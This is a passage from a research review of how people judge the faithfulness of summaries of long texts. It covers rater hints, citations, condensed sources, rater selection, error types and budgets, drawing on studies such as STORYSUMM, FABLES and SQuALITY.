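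Hints helped raters at first. On the first five units, raters with hand-made hints took about half as long as those without hints, saving nearly five minutes in total. Automatic hints saved about two and a half minutes. The advantage then disappeared, and over all units the raters with automatic hints were the slowest. Krishna and colleagues attribute this to raters getting to know the source as they work through a summary, so that they need less help finding things.

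These times probably leave out much of the initial reading. Five units at 115.6 seconds each take less than ten minutes, while reading a story takes at least 20 minutes. If raters read the story while the first unit was on the screen, that one long time would hardly affect the median.

All the raters had the full story and could search it, so the experiment varied the help they got, not how much they had to read. It therefore doesn't show that raters can manage with highlighted passages alone. The planted errors also suited hints unusually well. When someone changes a name in a true statement, the passage that supported the original contradicts the altered version, so a hint pointing to that passage lets the rater reject the unit without searching further. When the error is an invented event, there is no such passage for a hint to point to.

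The raters' comments about model-written summaries confirm this limitation. One said that for summaries with many errors the hints were "often a mess". Others reported that hints left out characters' names or confused similar objects from different parts of the source. Numbers in the PubMed summaries also caused problems. Krishna and colleagues conclude that hints help mainly when a summary is mostly correct and close to the source's wording. They advise telling raters to read the whole source, partly because relying on hints could bias their verdicts.

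### Judging only the cited text

Citations in a summary show raters which part of the source to check, and a narrow citation leaves them little to read. Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, measured the effect on three systems that summarize sets of news articles. One cited whole passages, another cited selected stretches of text, and Guan's own system linked individual claims to even shorter stretches. Three graduate students judged 255 claims from each system.

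| What the system cites | Tokens cited per claim | Average checking time | Claims judged fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole passages | 95 | 31 seconds | 68% |
| Selected stretches of text | 34 | 14 seconds | 82% |
| Stretches tied to individual claims | 22 | 9 seconds | 89% |

Checking time fell roughly in proportion to the amount of cited text, so the raters probably saved time mostly by reading less. Guan mixed the three systems' claims and balanced their order, so practice can't explain the difference. But the systems wrote different claims, and the systems with narrower citations also had more supported claims. If supported claims are quicker to judge, that would have shortened the times further.

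The raters saw only the cited text and couldn't open the full articles. Their instructions were to ignore anything else an article might say and to choose "not supported" if the cited text was insufficient. They therefore judged whether the citation supported the claim, not whether the claim was faithful to the full article.

A summary about a drug recall shows how ratings can change when raters see only the cited paragraphs. The summary attributes an impurity to an outside solvent supplier and says that patients should consult their doctors. It cites three paragraphs of one article, but the advice to patients comes from another. Raters who see only the cited paragraphs have to reject the advice, even though that part of the summary is correct. They would also accept the claim about the supplier without knowing that, according to a third article, investigators traced the contamination to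 the company's own plant.

Guan's sets of articles contain only about 1,200 words on average. A system that summarizes a novel must find the right sentences in far more text, and more of those sentences depend on distant context. Citations could still shorten the work if raters checked the cited text first and searched the full source only for claims it didn't support. At the rates in the table, they would have to search for about 8 of 24 claims with whole-passage citations, but only about 3 with the narrowest ones. This would prevent many false alarms but not the mistake about the supplier, because raters would have no reason to look beyond the cited text.

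### Judging against a condensed source

A condensed source gives raters the outline of the whole document instead of a few excerpts. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, used this approach to train a model to summarize novels. The model worked in stages:

1. A program cut the book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens, and the model summarized each one.
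2. The program joined 10 to 13 of these summaries, and the model summarized the result.
3. The process continued, usually for two more rounds, until a single summary covered the whole book.

Human raters compared summaries from every stage, judging each only against the text the model received as input. In the first round this text was the book itself, and in later rounds it was the model's own earlier summaries. Raters could therefore judge a summary of an entire novel without reading the novel. Reading a book and summarizing it took people more than 50 times as long as a single task of this kind.

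The weakness of this method is that mistakes in the condensed text become part of the standard for judging later summaries. In a passage from *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks the main character for her hand, which the rest of the chapter makes clear is an invitation to dance. The model saw only the passage and summarized the request as asking for "her hand in marriage". In the next round, raters comparing a new summary with this one would have to accept a mention of a marriage proposal and mark a correct mention of a dance as an error.

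Such mistakes can accumulate. Suppose that in each of four rounds, 95 percent of what the model writes is faithful to its input, and that earlier errors survive at the same rate as true statements. Then $0.95^4$, or about 81 percent, of the final summary is faithful to the book. Raters who see only the input to the last round would put the figure at 95 percent.

Small omissions can also add up. Wu and colleagues describe a book in which love or resentment grows through many small details. If each detail is too minor for a chapter summary, the condensed text leaves out the theme, and raters won't notice that the final summary lacks it. Condensed text can also be hard to follow, and raters agreed less with each other when they found the input summaries less coherent.

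Wu and colleagues also collected ratings from people who had read the books. They chose 40 popular books published in 2020, which the model had not seen in training. Two people read each book, which took more than 12 hours on average. Each reader then wrote a summary and rated the models' summaries and the other reader's from 1 to 7. The readers agreed on the relative quality of the models' summaries nearly 80 percent of the time. If chance agreement is 50 percent, this corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6. People who rated summaries of short Reddit posts in Stiennon and colleagues' study agreed slightly less often, so raters can agree reasonably well on summaries of a very long source, at least when they have read all of it.

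The full-book summaries got lower scores than the summaries from any single stage. Wu and colleagues attribute this to accumulated errors, which readers of the whole book could notice. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of partial reading, because the two sets of ratings concerned different summaries. Summarizing a 600-token passage is easier than summarizing a novel, so the passage summaries might have scored higher whoever rated them. The readers of the whole book had also just written their own summaries and rated another person's alongside the models', which may have made them stricter. A cleaner test would have people rate the same final summaries after reading either the book or only the summaries of its parts.

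Wu and colleagues also describe a compromise in which raters judge a summary against the book but use the model's earlier summaries as a guide, and can return to the original when those summaries are confusing or contradictory. The researchers didn't try this, partly because their models could take in only short texts and partly because it would have made the raters' task harder.

A fact-checking study compared condensed and full evidence more directly. In *Efficiency and Effectiveness of LLM-Based Summarization of Evidence in Crowdsourced Fact-Checking*, Roitero, Wright and colleagues (2025) had crowd workers judge 120 political statements on a six-level truthfulness scale. One group of 100 workers could open full web pages as evidence, while another group of 100 got summaries of the pages written by a small language model.

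Workers who read full pages and workers who read summaries each chose the same level as professional fact-checkers 31 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for random guessing. The average error was 1.27 levels with full pages and 1.30 with summaries. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.17 levels worse with summaries to 0.11 levels better. Workers with summaries agreed more with each other but weren't more accurate, perhaps because the shorter texts led more of them to the same conclusion, whether right or wrong.

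Workers needed 23.7 hours to make 600 judgments with full pages and 20.5 hours with summaries, a modest saving that allows about 15 percent more judgments in the same time. Roitero and colleagues put the gain at nearly double in their conclusion, but that doesn't match their measurements.

The difference may be small partly because few workers in either group read much. In about 85 percent of cases they opened only one link per statement, the minimum, and they spent just over two minutes on each judgment. The study therefore mostly compared a summary with whatever part of a web page someone reads in two minutes, and it provides little evidence about people who read every page carefully.

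The summaries were also tailored to the task. The model's prompt included the statement the worker had to check and instructions to focus on relevant points. Raters of a story summary with 24 units would need a separate text for each unit, because a general summary written in advance would leave out the evidence for many of them. Tailored extracts are closer to highlighted passages than a general summary is, and researchers sometimes give them to model raters for the same reason.

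### Ratings without the source

In the news study by Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, workers scored the coverage of summaries with and without the article. Without it, they had to imagine that each text was the summary of a longer article. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.93 across systems, but only 0.53 for individual summaries.

The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that the article changed people's minds about individual summaries. Single ratings were noisy, with an alpha of 0.35 without the article and 0.22 with it. If alpha is treated as the reliability of one rating, the averages of three ratings have reliabilities of about 0.61 and 0.46. Even if both sets measured exactly the same thing, their correlation could then be expected to reach only about

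$$\sqrt{0.61 \times 0.46} \approx 0.53$$

This estimate is rough, partly because it assumes that the errors in the two sets are unrelated, when workers may have had the same personal preferences in both. But it shows that noise alone could explain why the correlation was so much lower for single summaries.

Workers agreed with each other more when they had no article to read. Apparently their tastes in summaries were more alike than their opinions about what mattered in an article. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues looked at four workers who had each rated around 20 examples. The scores a worker gave with the article correlated at 0.40 with the same worker's scores without it, but at only 0.19 with other people's scores with the article.

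One example is an article about a football match in which Arsenal's goalkeeper collided with the Chelsea player Oscar. Without the article, workers gave GPT-3's summary an average of 3.66 out of 5 and that of another model, BRIO, 3.33. With the article, GPT-3's score rose to 4.00 and BRIO's stayed the same. Yet BRIO's summary contained 77 percent of the facts in the reference summary and GPT-3's only 33 percent. GPT-3's left out, for instance, that Oscar came off at half-time. The reference reflects one writer's choices, so the workers weren't necessarily wrong to prefer GPT-3's summary, but they preferred it with or without the article.

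Whether or not workers had the article, their scores were barely correlated across systems with how many of the reference facts a summary contained. After an adjustment for length, the correlations were 0.05 without the article and −0.09 with it. The correlation of 0.93 between the two sets of scores is therefore more likely to mean that workers who had the article made little use of it than that raters don't need the source. People who are given a source may not judge the summary against it, and they are probably less likely to do so when the source is longer.

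These ratings concerned coverage. When raters judge faithfulness without the source, they can only notice contradictions within the summary or with what they already know, and their knowledge can mislead them. In Wu and colleagues' study, a model's summary of a prequel to the *Hunger Games* trilogy mentioned characters from the trilogy who don't appear in the prequel, and a rater who had read the prequel noticed. Someone who knew only the trilogy would probably have taken the names as a sign that the summary was accurate. In science fiction, raters can also mistake accurate details for errors. A reader who doesn't know the Retief story might well think a summary is wrong to say that Flap-jacks look like old blankets.

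### What a direct test would need

None of these studies randomly assigned people to read all, part or none of the same long documents before judging the same summaries. Krishna and colleagues came close with their hint experiment, but all of their raters had the full story. Roitero and colleagues changed the evidence, but their task was different and their participants read little of the evidence.

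A direct test of partial reading would need summaries with several kinds of known errors. If the only errors were changed names, reading just the highlighted passages would seem more reliable than it is, so the summaries should also include invented events and statements that are true of one passage but wrong in context. Researchers would have to record how much each rater read and count missed errors and false alarms separately, since one can rise as the other falls without changing overall accuracy. If raters were 93 percent accurate after reading the full source and 85 percent accurate after reading part of it, each group would need about 240 independent verdicts for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That is more than twice the number of units in the hint experiment.

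Until someone runs such a test, the indirect evidence favors having raters read the whole source before judging faithfulness, then use search or hints to locate details. The case for full reading is even stronger when they judge coverage.

If full reading is too expensive, raters can still separate claims the source contradicts from claims they found no evidence for. FABLES had a similar label, "can't verify". Suppose a rater reads part of a story and finds support for 17 of a summary's 24 claims, a contradiction for 2, and nothing on the other 5. A yes-or-no format would force the rater to guess about those 5. With a third label, the researcher can report that between 71 and 92 percent of the claims are faithful, provided the passages the rater found aren't misleading out of context.

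## Who the raters are and which errors they miss

Raters who read the whole source can agree on almost every sentence of a summary and still miss the same errors. *STORYSUMM*, a 2024 study of story summaries, measured this most clearly by having several groups of people check the same summaries in different ways and comparing what each group found.

### One set of summaries, checked three ways

The researchers collected 32 amateur stories from Reddit and had three language models summarize each one. The stories average 767 words and the 96 summaries 139. Three groups then checked every summary:

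- Three freelancers judged each sentence separately and gave a reason whenever they rejected one. A summary counted as unfaithful if at least two of them rejected the same sentence.
- Three of the researchers each labeled every summary as faithful or unfaithful, then discussed their disagreements until they settled on one answer. They did this before seeing anyone else's labels.
- Three other freelancers read a list of possible errors proposed by GPT-4, wrote whether they agreed with each one, and then labeled the whole summary.

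The freelancers who judged sentences had a kappa of 0.85, high enough that most studies would treat their labels as correct. They accepted 61 of the 96 summaries (63.5 percent), but after merging the results of all three checks, the researchers considered only 36 (37.5 percent) faithful. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Who checked | Unfaithful summaries found, out of 60 | Faithful summaries wrongly rejected, out of 36 |
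|---|---|---|
| Freelancers, sentence by sentence | 35 | Not measured |
| Researchers, after discussion | 43 | Not measured |
| Freelancers with GPT-4's suggestions | 50 | 15 |

The freelancers who judged sentences missed 25 of the 60 unfaithful summaries, even though they rarely disagreed. The three researchers found more, although they had initially all given the same label to only 46 percent of the summaries (kappa 0.27). Discussion, as well as skill, may explain why they did better. When one researcher noticed an error, the other two could look again. The freelancers worked separately, and an error that only one of them noticed didn't count.

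Zhang and colleagues suggest in *Averaging Bias* that checking every statement is tiring, so raters rely on an overall impression and pass flawed summaries. That explanation fits less well here, because the freelancers had to judge each sentence. They must have overlooked most of these errors or read the story differently.

### How the researchers merged the labels

The researchers counted a summary as unfaithful if either they or the freelancers who judged sentences had rejected it, which gave 54 summaries. They then reviewed the 21 others that only the freelancers with GPT-4's suggestions had rejected, and they confirmed 6 of those rejections and dismissed 15.

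In one of the false alarms, a summary described a character named Hope as the victim of a curse. GPT-4 suggested that this was wrong, and the freelancers agreed, because the curse is aimed at Hope's father. But Hope suffers under it too and says that she was the one cursed to this life.

The merged labels may themselves contain false alarms, since the researchers accepted every rejection from the other two groups. They may also still be missing errors. A rough estimate comes from the overlap between two groups that worked independently. Of the 35 summaries that the freelancers rejected sentence by sentence, the researchers also rejected 24, or 69 percent. If they found the same share of all unfaithful summaries, their 43 rejections imply a total of

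$$N = \frac{35 \times 43}{24} \approx 63$$

That is only three more than in the merged labels. But the calculation assumes that an error one group missed was no harder than average for the other group to find. Both groups probably missed subtle errors, so the true number is likely to be higher. The estimate also counts summaries with errors rather than individual errors, so it leaves out any unnoticed errors in summaries already known to contain one.

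### Easy and hard errors

The researchers called an unfaithful summary easy if all three groups rejected it and hard if at least one group missed it. There were 20 easy cases and 40 hard ones. Of the hard cases, the freelancers who judged sentences found 37.5 percent, the researchers 57.5 percent, and the freelancers with suggestions 75 percent. Twelve of the hard cases were found by only one group.

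Easy errors tended to involve central events. In one story, a character trades a gold coin for 3 silver ones, but the summary said 15. Hard errors more often involved a minor detail or a slight change of meaning. One summary said that a man turned a woman down and called her a Karen, but in the story the man's husband insults her. Only the freelancers with GPT-4's suggestions caught this error.

Another summary was about a stray terrier named Tomorrow. The dog believes that this is his name because a girl used to tell him, "I'll see you tomorrow." A reader can work out that he has misunderstood, but the summary repeats his mistake as fact, and only the researchers caught it. Searching the story for the word "tomorrow" would not have revealed the error, because the story does say that this was his name.

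A model's suggestions don't always help raters find errors. In a trial with 33 of the summaries, four freelancers read a critique written by Claude before labeling each summary. They found 9 of the 25 unfaithful summaries and rejected 3 faithful ones. Four freelancers who worked without critiques found 12 and rejected no faithful ones. Claude could mention an error in a critique and still conclude that the summary was consistent overall, which may have reassured the raters.

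### What carries over to longer sources

A 767-word story takes three to six minutes to read at the pace people read the SQuALITY stories, so raters could easily have reread it whenever they were unsure. Forgetting a scene or failing to find it can therefore explain few of the errors they missed. They must have misread the story or skimmed over a detail. People make these mistakes with long sources too, and with a novel they also forget things and can't recheck everything.

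The exact percentages probably don't carry over. The short-story summaries are almost a fifth as long as their stories, so they retell many of the small details that produced hard errors. The summaries in SQuALITY and FABLES are much more condensed and have to focus on central events, where the short-story raters spotted errors more easily. But a brief statement about a novel may depend on many scenes, which makes it harder to check. The short stories were also written by amateurs and were sometimes confusing, although the researchers removed those too ambiguous for them to agree on.

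### Crowd workers, freelancers and researchers

Before its main experiment, *STORYSUMM* compared raters from Amazon Mechanical Turk, where crowd workers do small tasks for small fees, with raters from Upwork, where clients hire freelancers individually. Four people from each marketplace labeled the summaries, and a summary counted as faithful if at least three of the four accepted it. The comparison appears to have used the 33 summaries by older models, for which the later results are also available.

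| Who checked | Summaries accepted as faithful |
|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 97% |
| Freelancers, one label per summary | 64% |
| Freelancers, sentence by sentence | 55% |
| Researchers, after discussion | 45% |
| Freelancers with GPT-4's suggestions | 33% |
| Merged labels | 24% |

The crowd workers' answers were close to those of someone who accepts every summary without reading the story, so anyone relying on them would have concluded that these models almost never made mistakes. The choice of raters affected the results more than the method did here. Replacing crowd workers with freelancers lowered the share of accepted summaries by 33 percentage points, while having freelancers judge sentences instead of whole summaries lowered it by 9.

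Krishna and colleagues found a similar gap with SQuALITY summaries in which half of the tested clauses were false. The crowd workers had a "Master's" qualification from Mechanical Turk and approval for at least 90 percent of their past work. They judged 62 percent of the clauses correctly, little better than the 50 percent they would have got by accepting every clause. Freelancers with professional writing experience judged 90 percent correctly.

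Approval records did not guarantee attention in the hotel study either. Schmidtová and colleagues hired native English speakers with approval rates above 90 percent and promised a bonus for passing two attention checks, but only 24 percent passed both. They concluded that crowd workers are unsuitable for judging longer texts when the task may be subjective. The pass rate also depends on the task and the check. In an older dataset of hotel highlights, where raters chose one of four labels per highlight and had to pass a single attention check, about two thirds of the judgments came from people who passed.

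Freelancers and researchers may also do better because of their pay and working conditions, or because they were selected individually. None of these comparisons separates the effects, so they don't show that crowd workers can't do the job at all. But an unscreened group of crowd workers is a poor choice for finding errors.

Even careful raters may give different answers because they know different things. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* gives the example of a news article about the golfer Jack Nicklaus, who first wore a green jacket in 1963 and collected his sixth in 1986. A summary said that he won the Masters Tournament six times. A golf fan knows that the winner gets a green jacket and would accept the claim, but someone else might reject it as unsupported. On average, about 9 percent of the sentences in the study's model-written summaries needed such outside knowledge. The researchers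 gave these sentences a separate label and required raters to cite a reliable outside source, so the verdict no longer depended on what a rater already knew.

### Qualification tests

Researchers often select raters with a qualification test, a short task with known answers. Krishna and colleagues tested nine freelancers and hired the six who scored at least 85 percent. To be hired to judge sentences for *STORYSUMM*, freelancers had to check four sentences about a short story and get all four right. One of these sentences mentioned a promotion that wasn't in the story, and another was commentary rather than a claim about the plot.

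On a test with known answers, agreement can be a reasonable guide to accuracy. Suppose half of the clauses are false, and each rater is right with probability *a*, independently of the others and equally often on true and false clauses. The expected kappa is then

$$\kappa = (2a-1)^2$$

This gives an agreement of 0.06 for the crowd workers, who were 62 percent accurate, and 0.64 for the freelancers, who were 90 percent accurate. These figures are not far from the 0.15 and 0.71 that Krishna and colleagues observed. The relationship doesn't hold when raters make the same mistakes, as the freelancers in the story study did. A researcher can therefore learn more from planted errors than from agreement alone, but only about errors like the ones planted.

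A single passage is usually enough to refute a planted error such as a changed name or an added "not". There is often less direct evidence against real errors, such as a misreading of a character's feelings. A test in which half the clauses are false also encourages raters to keep looking for mistakes. In an actual study, they may read dozens of accurate statements before a false one, and their attention may drift. All three freelancers who judged sentences for *STORYSUMM* had perfect scores on their test but missed 25 of the 60 unfaithful summaries.

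A more demanding screening procedure produced raters who agreed well with each other but were not necessarily right. In *A Needle in a Haystack*, Zhang, Mille and colleagues (2023) started with 200 experienced Mechanical Turk workers. The workers studied examples, explained the instructions in their own words, and rated three summaries on six yes-or-no questions. The 26 who passed, with at most a few mistakes, were invited to score 40 more summaries from 1 to 10 on how well each one captured the important content. Twelve workers finished, 6 percent of the original group.

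The best-matched pair among these workers had a kappa of 0.55, while researchers who did the same task reached only 0.27. But on a subset of the data, the workers agreed with experts less than Zhang, Mille and colleagues had hoped, and the team concluded that the workers needed more training in correctness. Selecting people who agree with each other can produce a group with the same bad habits.

One of the twelve workers also agreed poorly with the rest. According to activity logs, this person usually submitted a task in less time than it would take to read the article at 130 words per minute. Removing the worker raised Krippendorff's alpha from 0.40 to 0.45. The same check would be useful for long sources, where the difference in time between reading and skipping is much larger. At that speed, a SQuALITY story takes 40 minutes, so someone who finishes in ten can't have read it closely, though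 someone who takes 40 may only have left the page open.

Passing a test doesn't ensure that a rater will do good work later. In a manual check of 108 errors that people had marked in texts, *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) found that the quality of crowd workers' marks varied even though the workers had passed a qualification task. A harder test could use real errors that earlier raters missed, such as the dog's name or the husband's insult. It could also include long runs of accurate statements to check whether raters stay attentive.

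### Raters who have already read the book

For FABLES, Kim and colleagues avoided paying for reading time by hiring 14 native English speakers who had already read recent novels. They bought copies of 26 books the raters said they had read and gave the raters the searchable text. They required raters to have read the whole book closely, but didn't expect them to reread it to judge most claims.

Raters therefore know the whole plot when they judge a claim, but their ratings depend on memory. Most of the books came out in 2023 and the models wrote the summaries in February 2024, so a rater could have finished a book about a year earlier. Someone who remembers the plot only roughly may accept a false claim because it sounds like something from the book.

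To guard against this, Kim and colleagues asked raters for a reason and quotations from the book. Raters supplied quotations for all but 107 of the 3,158 claims, so they usually had to return to the text. But they may have decided on their answers before looking for quotations. One rater reported being "able to tell right away whether the claim was true or false," but having trouble finding quotations for abstract claims. A rater looking for a passage to support an answer may stop at the first one that fits and miss a scene that contradicts the answer.

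Kim and colleagues took the raters' word that they had read the books. Someone who had only skimmed a novel or read reviews of it could have claimed to have read it. The detailed reasons and quotations make this less likely, though a short quiz about minor scenes would have been a more direct check. Letting raters choose the books also shaped the sample. Twelve of the 26 are at least partly romances and only one is nonfiction, so the results may be a poor guide to how well people would check summaries of histories or biographies.

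The greatest weakness is that 24 of the 26 books had only one rater, because few available freelancers had read the same recent novel. For those books, we can't tell which errors a second rater would have caught.

For the other two books, when one reader rejected a claim, the other also rejected it about two times in three. If all of these rejections were correct and the readers missed errors independently, each reader found about two thirds of the false claims. The real share could be higher if some rejections were mistaken, or lower if both readers tended to miss the same errors. Either way, the FABLES labels probably leave some false claims undetected.

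### Which false claims raters found in book summaries

Kim and colleagues labeled 205 claims that raters had rejected as unfaithful, leaving out 42 whose problem was unclear. A claim could have more than one label.

| What the claim is about | Share | Example of a false claim | Why the rater rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A character's or relationship's state | 38.6% | Roman's father pressures him to join the family business | The father pays bribes to get Roman his dream job |
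| An event | 31.5% | Patricia confronts June about selling a manuscript | She never does |
| Cause and effect | 11.2% | Alan becomes a suspect because the murders are so meticulous | He is a suspect because he abused Lilly |
| The book as a whole | 11.2% | The narrative is non-linear | It is largely linear |
| A character's thoughts or feelings | 7.5% | Juniper admires Athena | Nothing in the book shows this |

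They also recorded what a reader had to do to refute each claim. The book directly contradicted 36.8 percent of the claims. One summary said that a character had a brief affair with a doctor, but the book says that the two are married. Another 50.2 percent required indirect reasoning, meaning the reader had to infer from the story that the claim was wrong. For example, one summary said that Dean stirs up tensions with a palace server named Fawn. The rater rejected this because the scene only shows another character, Rennick, being protective of someone, and nothing in the book implies any tension.

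The remaining rejections were matters of opinion (7.2 percent) or depended on information from outside the book (5.7 percent). For example, one claim called *Wildfire* the first book in its series, but the rater knew it was the second.

These figures cover only the errors that raters caught. Errors that need indirect reasoning are probably easier to miss, so they may make up more than 50.2 percent of all false claims. Qualification tests based on altered names and negations mostly contain direct errors, which made up little more than a third of the errors found in the summaries of novels. These tests are least informative about how well a rater handles indirect errors, the most common kind in book summaries.

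Misread feelings and relationships also caused trouble in the short stories. In one from *STORYSUMM*, the narrator visits the grave of a cruel mother, whose voice begins with "You brat!" and recites old grievances. The narrator laughs and says that at least the mother can't hurt anyone now. Three models described this as a fond reunion. The story at first calls the mother sweet and witty, so a rater could easily find a sentence that seems to support the summaries. To reject them, the rater has to see that the later conversation changes the meaning of that description.

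Zhang and colleagues found a broader mix of errors in shorter summaries that human raters had judged faithful. The confirmed errors included invented content, swapped names, distorted events, overstatements and statements attributed to the wrong person. Some of these are as simple as the errors in qualification tests, so raters miss simple mistakes as well as subtle ones.

### Whether newer models make errors that are harder to find

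*STORYSUMM* predicted in 2024 that errors would become harder to detect as models improved. Its evidence was that the freelancers who judged sentences were less often unanimous about errors in summaries by newer models. This trend is weaker in the merged labels.

| | Older models (Davinci-3, ChatGPT, Claude 2) | Newer models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 33 | 63 |
| Unfaithful, according to the freelancers | 15 | 20 |
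| Share of these that one freelancer missed | 40% | 75% |
| Unfaithful, according to the merged labels | 25 | 35 |
| Share of these that at least one group missed | 60% | 71% |

With so few summaries, either difference could be due to chance. The older and newer models also summarized different stories, and some stories may have been harder to understand. The newer models did produce a smaller share of unfaithful summaries, 56 percent compared with 76 percent.

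No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the three checks with current models or long sources. Newer evidence shows that summaries still contain errors, but not how many of them human raters miss. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, about 6 percent of the sentences in GPT-5's summaries were unfaithful. Two graduate students with published research in the field labeled the sentences and reviewed each other's work. Five models then judged most of the sentences, and the students rechecked any label that at least one model disagreed with. This step can catch the students' oversights, but not errors that all five models also missed.

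Liu and colleagues checked summaries by five models from 2026 with automatic tools and found that errors persisted especially in claims that required reasoning or synthesis. These resemble the indirect errors in FABLES, so they may be harder for people to find. The models also wrote more simply than people did and followed the order of the source more closely. That could make their summaries easier to check, since a rater can look for evidence in roughly the same order as the claims, but it is unclear whether this outweighs the difficulty of finding indirect errors.

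People can identify errors in summaries of very long texts with enough help. For *LongNovel* (2026), two people validated 204 summaries of sources of about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens. They compared each false summary side by side with an accurate one and checked both against the source. Their agreement on which summaries contained errors was 0.902. But comparing two summaries draws attention to where they differ, and many of the errors were inserted deliberately, using models. Someone rating a single summary has no accurate version to compare it with and doesn't know whether it contains an error.

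## What ratings cost and what partial judging saves

Additional raters can catch errors that one rater misses, but each has to read the source before judging anything. Of the 162 papers on long summaries that Krishna and colleagues surveyed, 20 described human evaluation as time-consuming, difficult and expensive. Having each rater judge only a random share of a summary's units reduces the work, but the reading takes just as long.

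### A simple cost model

For one source, the raters' total working time is

$$H = R\,(L + S\,n\,t)$$

where *R* is the number of raters, *L* is the time one rater needs to read the source, *S* is the number of summaries of that source, *n* is the number of units each rater judges per summary, and *t* is the time per unit. Multiplying by the number of sources and the hourly wage gives the cost of a study.

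The table below applies the formula to one rater and three kinds of source. Krishna and colleagues told raters to spend 15 minutes reading each biomedical article. The articles average 3,092 words, which implies a speed of about 206 words per minute. At that speed, a SQuALITY story takes 25 minutes. For novels, Wu and colleagues report an average reading time of over 12 hours. The time per unit is 41.4 seconds, the median in Krishna and colleagues' test with planted errors. A summary of an article has about 21 units, and a summary of a story or novel has about 24. In the last row, the rater also writes reasons and finds quotations, as in FABLES.

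| Source | Reading | Judging one summary | Reading as a share of the time, one summary | Same, five summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical article | 15 minutes | 14 minutes | 51% | 17% |
| Short story | 25 minutes | 17 minutes | 60% | 23% |
| Novel | 12 hours | 17 minutes | 98% | 90% |
| Novel, with reasons and quotations | 12 hours | 2.2 hours | 85% | 52% |

For articles and stories, reading the text takes about as long as judging one summary, so judging soon takes up most of the time as the number of summaries grows. For a novel, reading takes up most of the time even with five summaries, unless raters have to document every verdict. The third row probably understates the judging time, since checking a detail is harder in a novel than in a story.

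Researchers usually have each rater judge several summaries of the same source to save reading time. Judging five summaries of one story takes 108 minutes, or about 22 minutes per summary, compared with 42 minutes per summary if each were of a different story. For a novel, the time per summary falls from over 12 hours to less than 3.

Wu and colleagues saved time even on short passages by having raters compare more than two summaries of each one. Raters took about 2.5 minutes to read a passage and another 1.5 to compare two summaries of it. When they compared three summaries in all possible pairs, the reading time fell to about 0.8 minutes per comparison. Each comparison then took 1.8 minutes in total, less than the 2.3 minutes expected from the shared reading alone.

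Judgments about summaries of the same document carry less information than the same number of judgments spread across different documents. A rater who prefers summary A to B and B to C will almost certainly prefer A to C, so the last comparison adds little. A rater who misremembers a scene may also make the same mistake in judging every summary that mentions it. But systems are easier to compare when they summarize the same document, because none has an easier text.

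Wu and colleagues found that reading and summarizing a whole book took more than 50 times as long as doing the same for a short text. The ratio for rating summaries is different because it depends on how many judgments follow each reading. Reading a novel to make a single comparison would take about 360 times as long as a two-minute rating of a passage. If the rater made three comparisons per novel, the ratio per comparison would fall to about 120.

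### What researchers have paid

For whole-summary ratings of articles, Krishna and colleagues suggested a 35-minute workflow for each set of three summaries:

1. Read the article for 15 minutes.
2. Spend 5 minutes reading and rating each of the three summaries.
3. Use the last 5 minutes to compare the ratings and adjust them.

At $20 an hour, this costs $11.67 per article, or just under $4 per summary for each rater. These costs are based on estimated times. According to Krishna and colleagues, most freelancers finished within the estimate, but some took half an hour to an hour longer, and the researchers paid them for the extra time.

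The people who judged units for Krishna and colleagues earned $15 to $16.50 an hour. At the median speed, each unit cost 17 to 19 cents to judge, and the 24 units of a story summary cost a little over $4, excluding the time spent reading the story. Rating a whole summary costs about $2.20, also excluding reading, so judging every unit costs roughly twice as much.

Because of a learning effect, raters took longer on the first five units, with a median of 115.6 seconds each without hints. They sped up markedly after about the first fifth of a summary's units, with or without hints. The slow start adds about six minutes, and judging fewer units doesn't avoid this unless a rater judges fewer than five.

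Claims about novels cost far more to judge. Kim and colleagues paid raters $200 per book to judge five summaries, or $40 per summary, which took about 11 hours per book. Judging all 3,158 claims cost $5,200, or about $1.65 each, not counting the time raters had spent reading the books beforehand without pay. Each claim took more than five minutes, about eight times as long as a unit in Krishna and colleagues' test. The raters spent much of this time looking for quotations, which averaged 195 tokens per claim, and writing reasons and comments.

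Kim and colleagues paid raters a flat fee, and because working time had a standard deviation of more than six hours, hourly pay varied widely. A rater who finished in 5 hours earned $40 an hour, while one who needed 17 earned less than $12. A flat fee makes the budget predictable but encourages raters to hurry. Krishna and colleagues avoided that incentive by paying by the hour, which makes the total cost uncertain.

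Kim and colleagues put the price of an additional rater at $200 to $250 per book. Hiring a second rater for each of the 24 books that had only one would have added $4,800 to $6,000, roughly doubling the cost of the study. By comparison, having GPT-4 divide all 130 summaries into claims cost about $8.

Expert raters can be expensive even when they have no source to read. Bologna and colleagues paid physicians $25 an hour to judge answers to patients' questions. Judging a whole answer took about 4 minutes and cost $1.66, while judging six of its sentences took nearly 8 minutes and cost $3.19. The physicians found judging sentences more mentally and physically demanding but less frustrating, and they felt more successful at it.

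| Task | Time per rater | Price per rater |
|---|---|---|
| Whole summary of an article, including reading (Krishna and colleagues) | 12 minutes | $3.89 |
| One unit of a story summary, without reading (Krishna and colleagues) | 41 seconds | $0.17–0.19 |
| One claim about a novel, without reading (Kim and colleagues) | 5.4 minutes | $1.65 |
| Summary of a novel, without reading (Kim and colleagues) | 2.2 hours | $40 |
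| Whole medical answer (Bologna and colleagues) | 4 minutes | $1.66 |
| Six sentences of a medical answer (Bologna and colleagues) | 8 minutes | $3.19 |

### A budget for 50 stories

Suppose a researcher wants to compare three systems on 50 short stories. The following budget uses Krishna and colleagues' times and these assumptions:

- Each story has 5,194 words and three summaries of 24 units each.
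- Three raters read each story, at 206 words per minute.
- For whole-summary ratings, raters spend 5 minutes on each summary and 5 minutes adjusting their scores.
- For unit-level judgment, each of the first five units per story takes 115.6 seconds and every later unit takes 41.4 seconds.
- Everyone earns $20 an hour, and the budget leaves out recruitment, training and breaks.

| | Whole-summary ratings | All units | Half the units |
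|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, per rater and story | 25 minutes | 25 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Judging, per rater and story | 20 minutes | 56 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Total for the study | 113 hours | 203 hours | 141 hours |
| Cost of the study | $2,260 | $4,050 | $2,810 |
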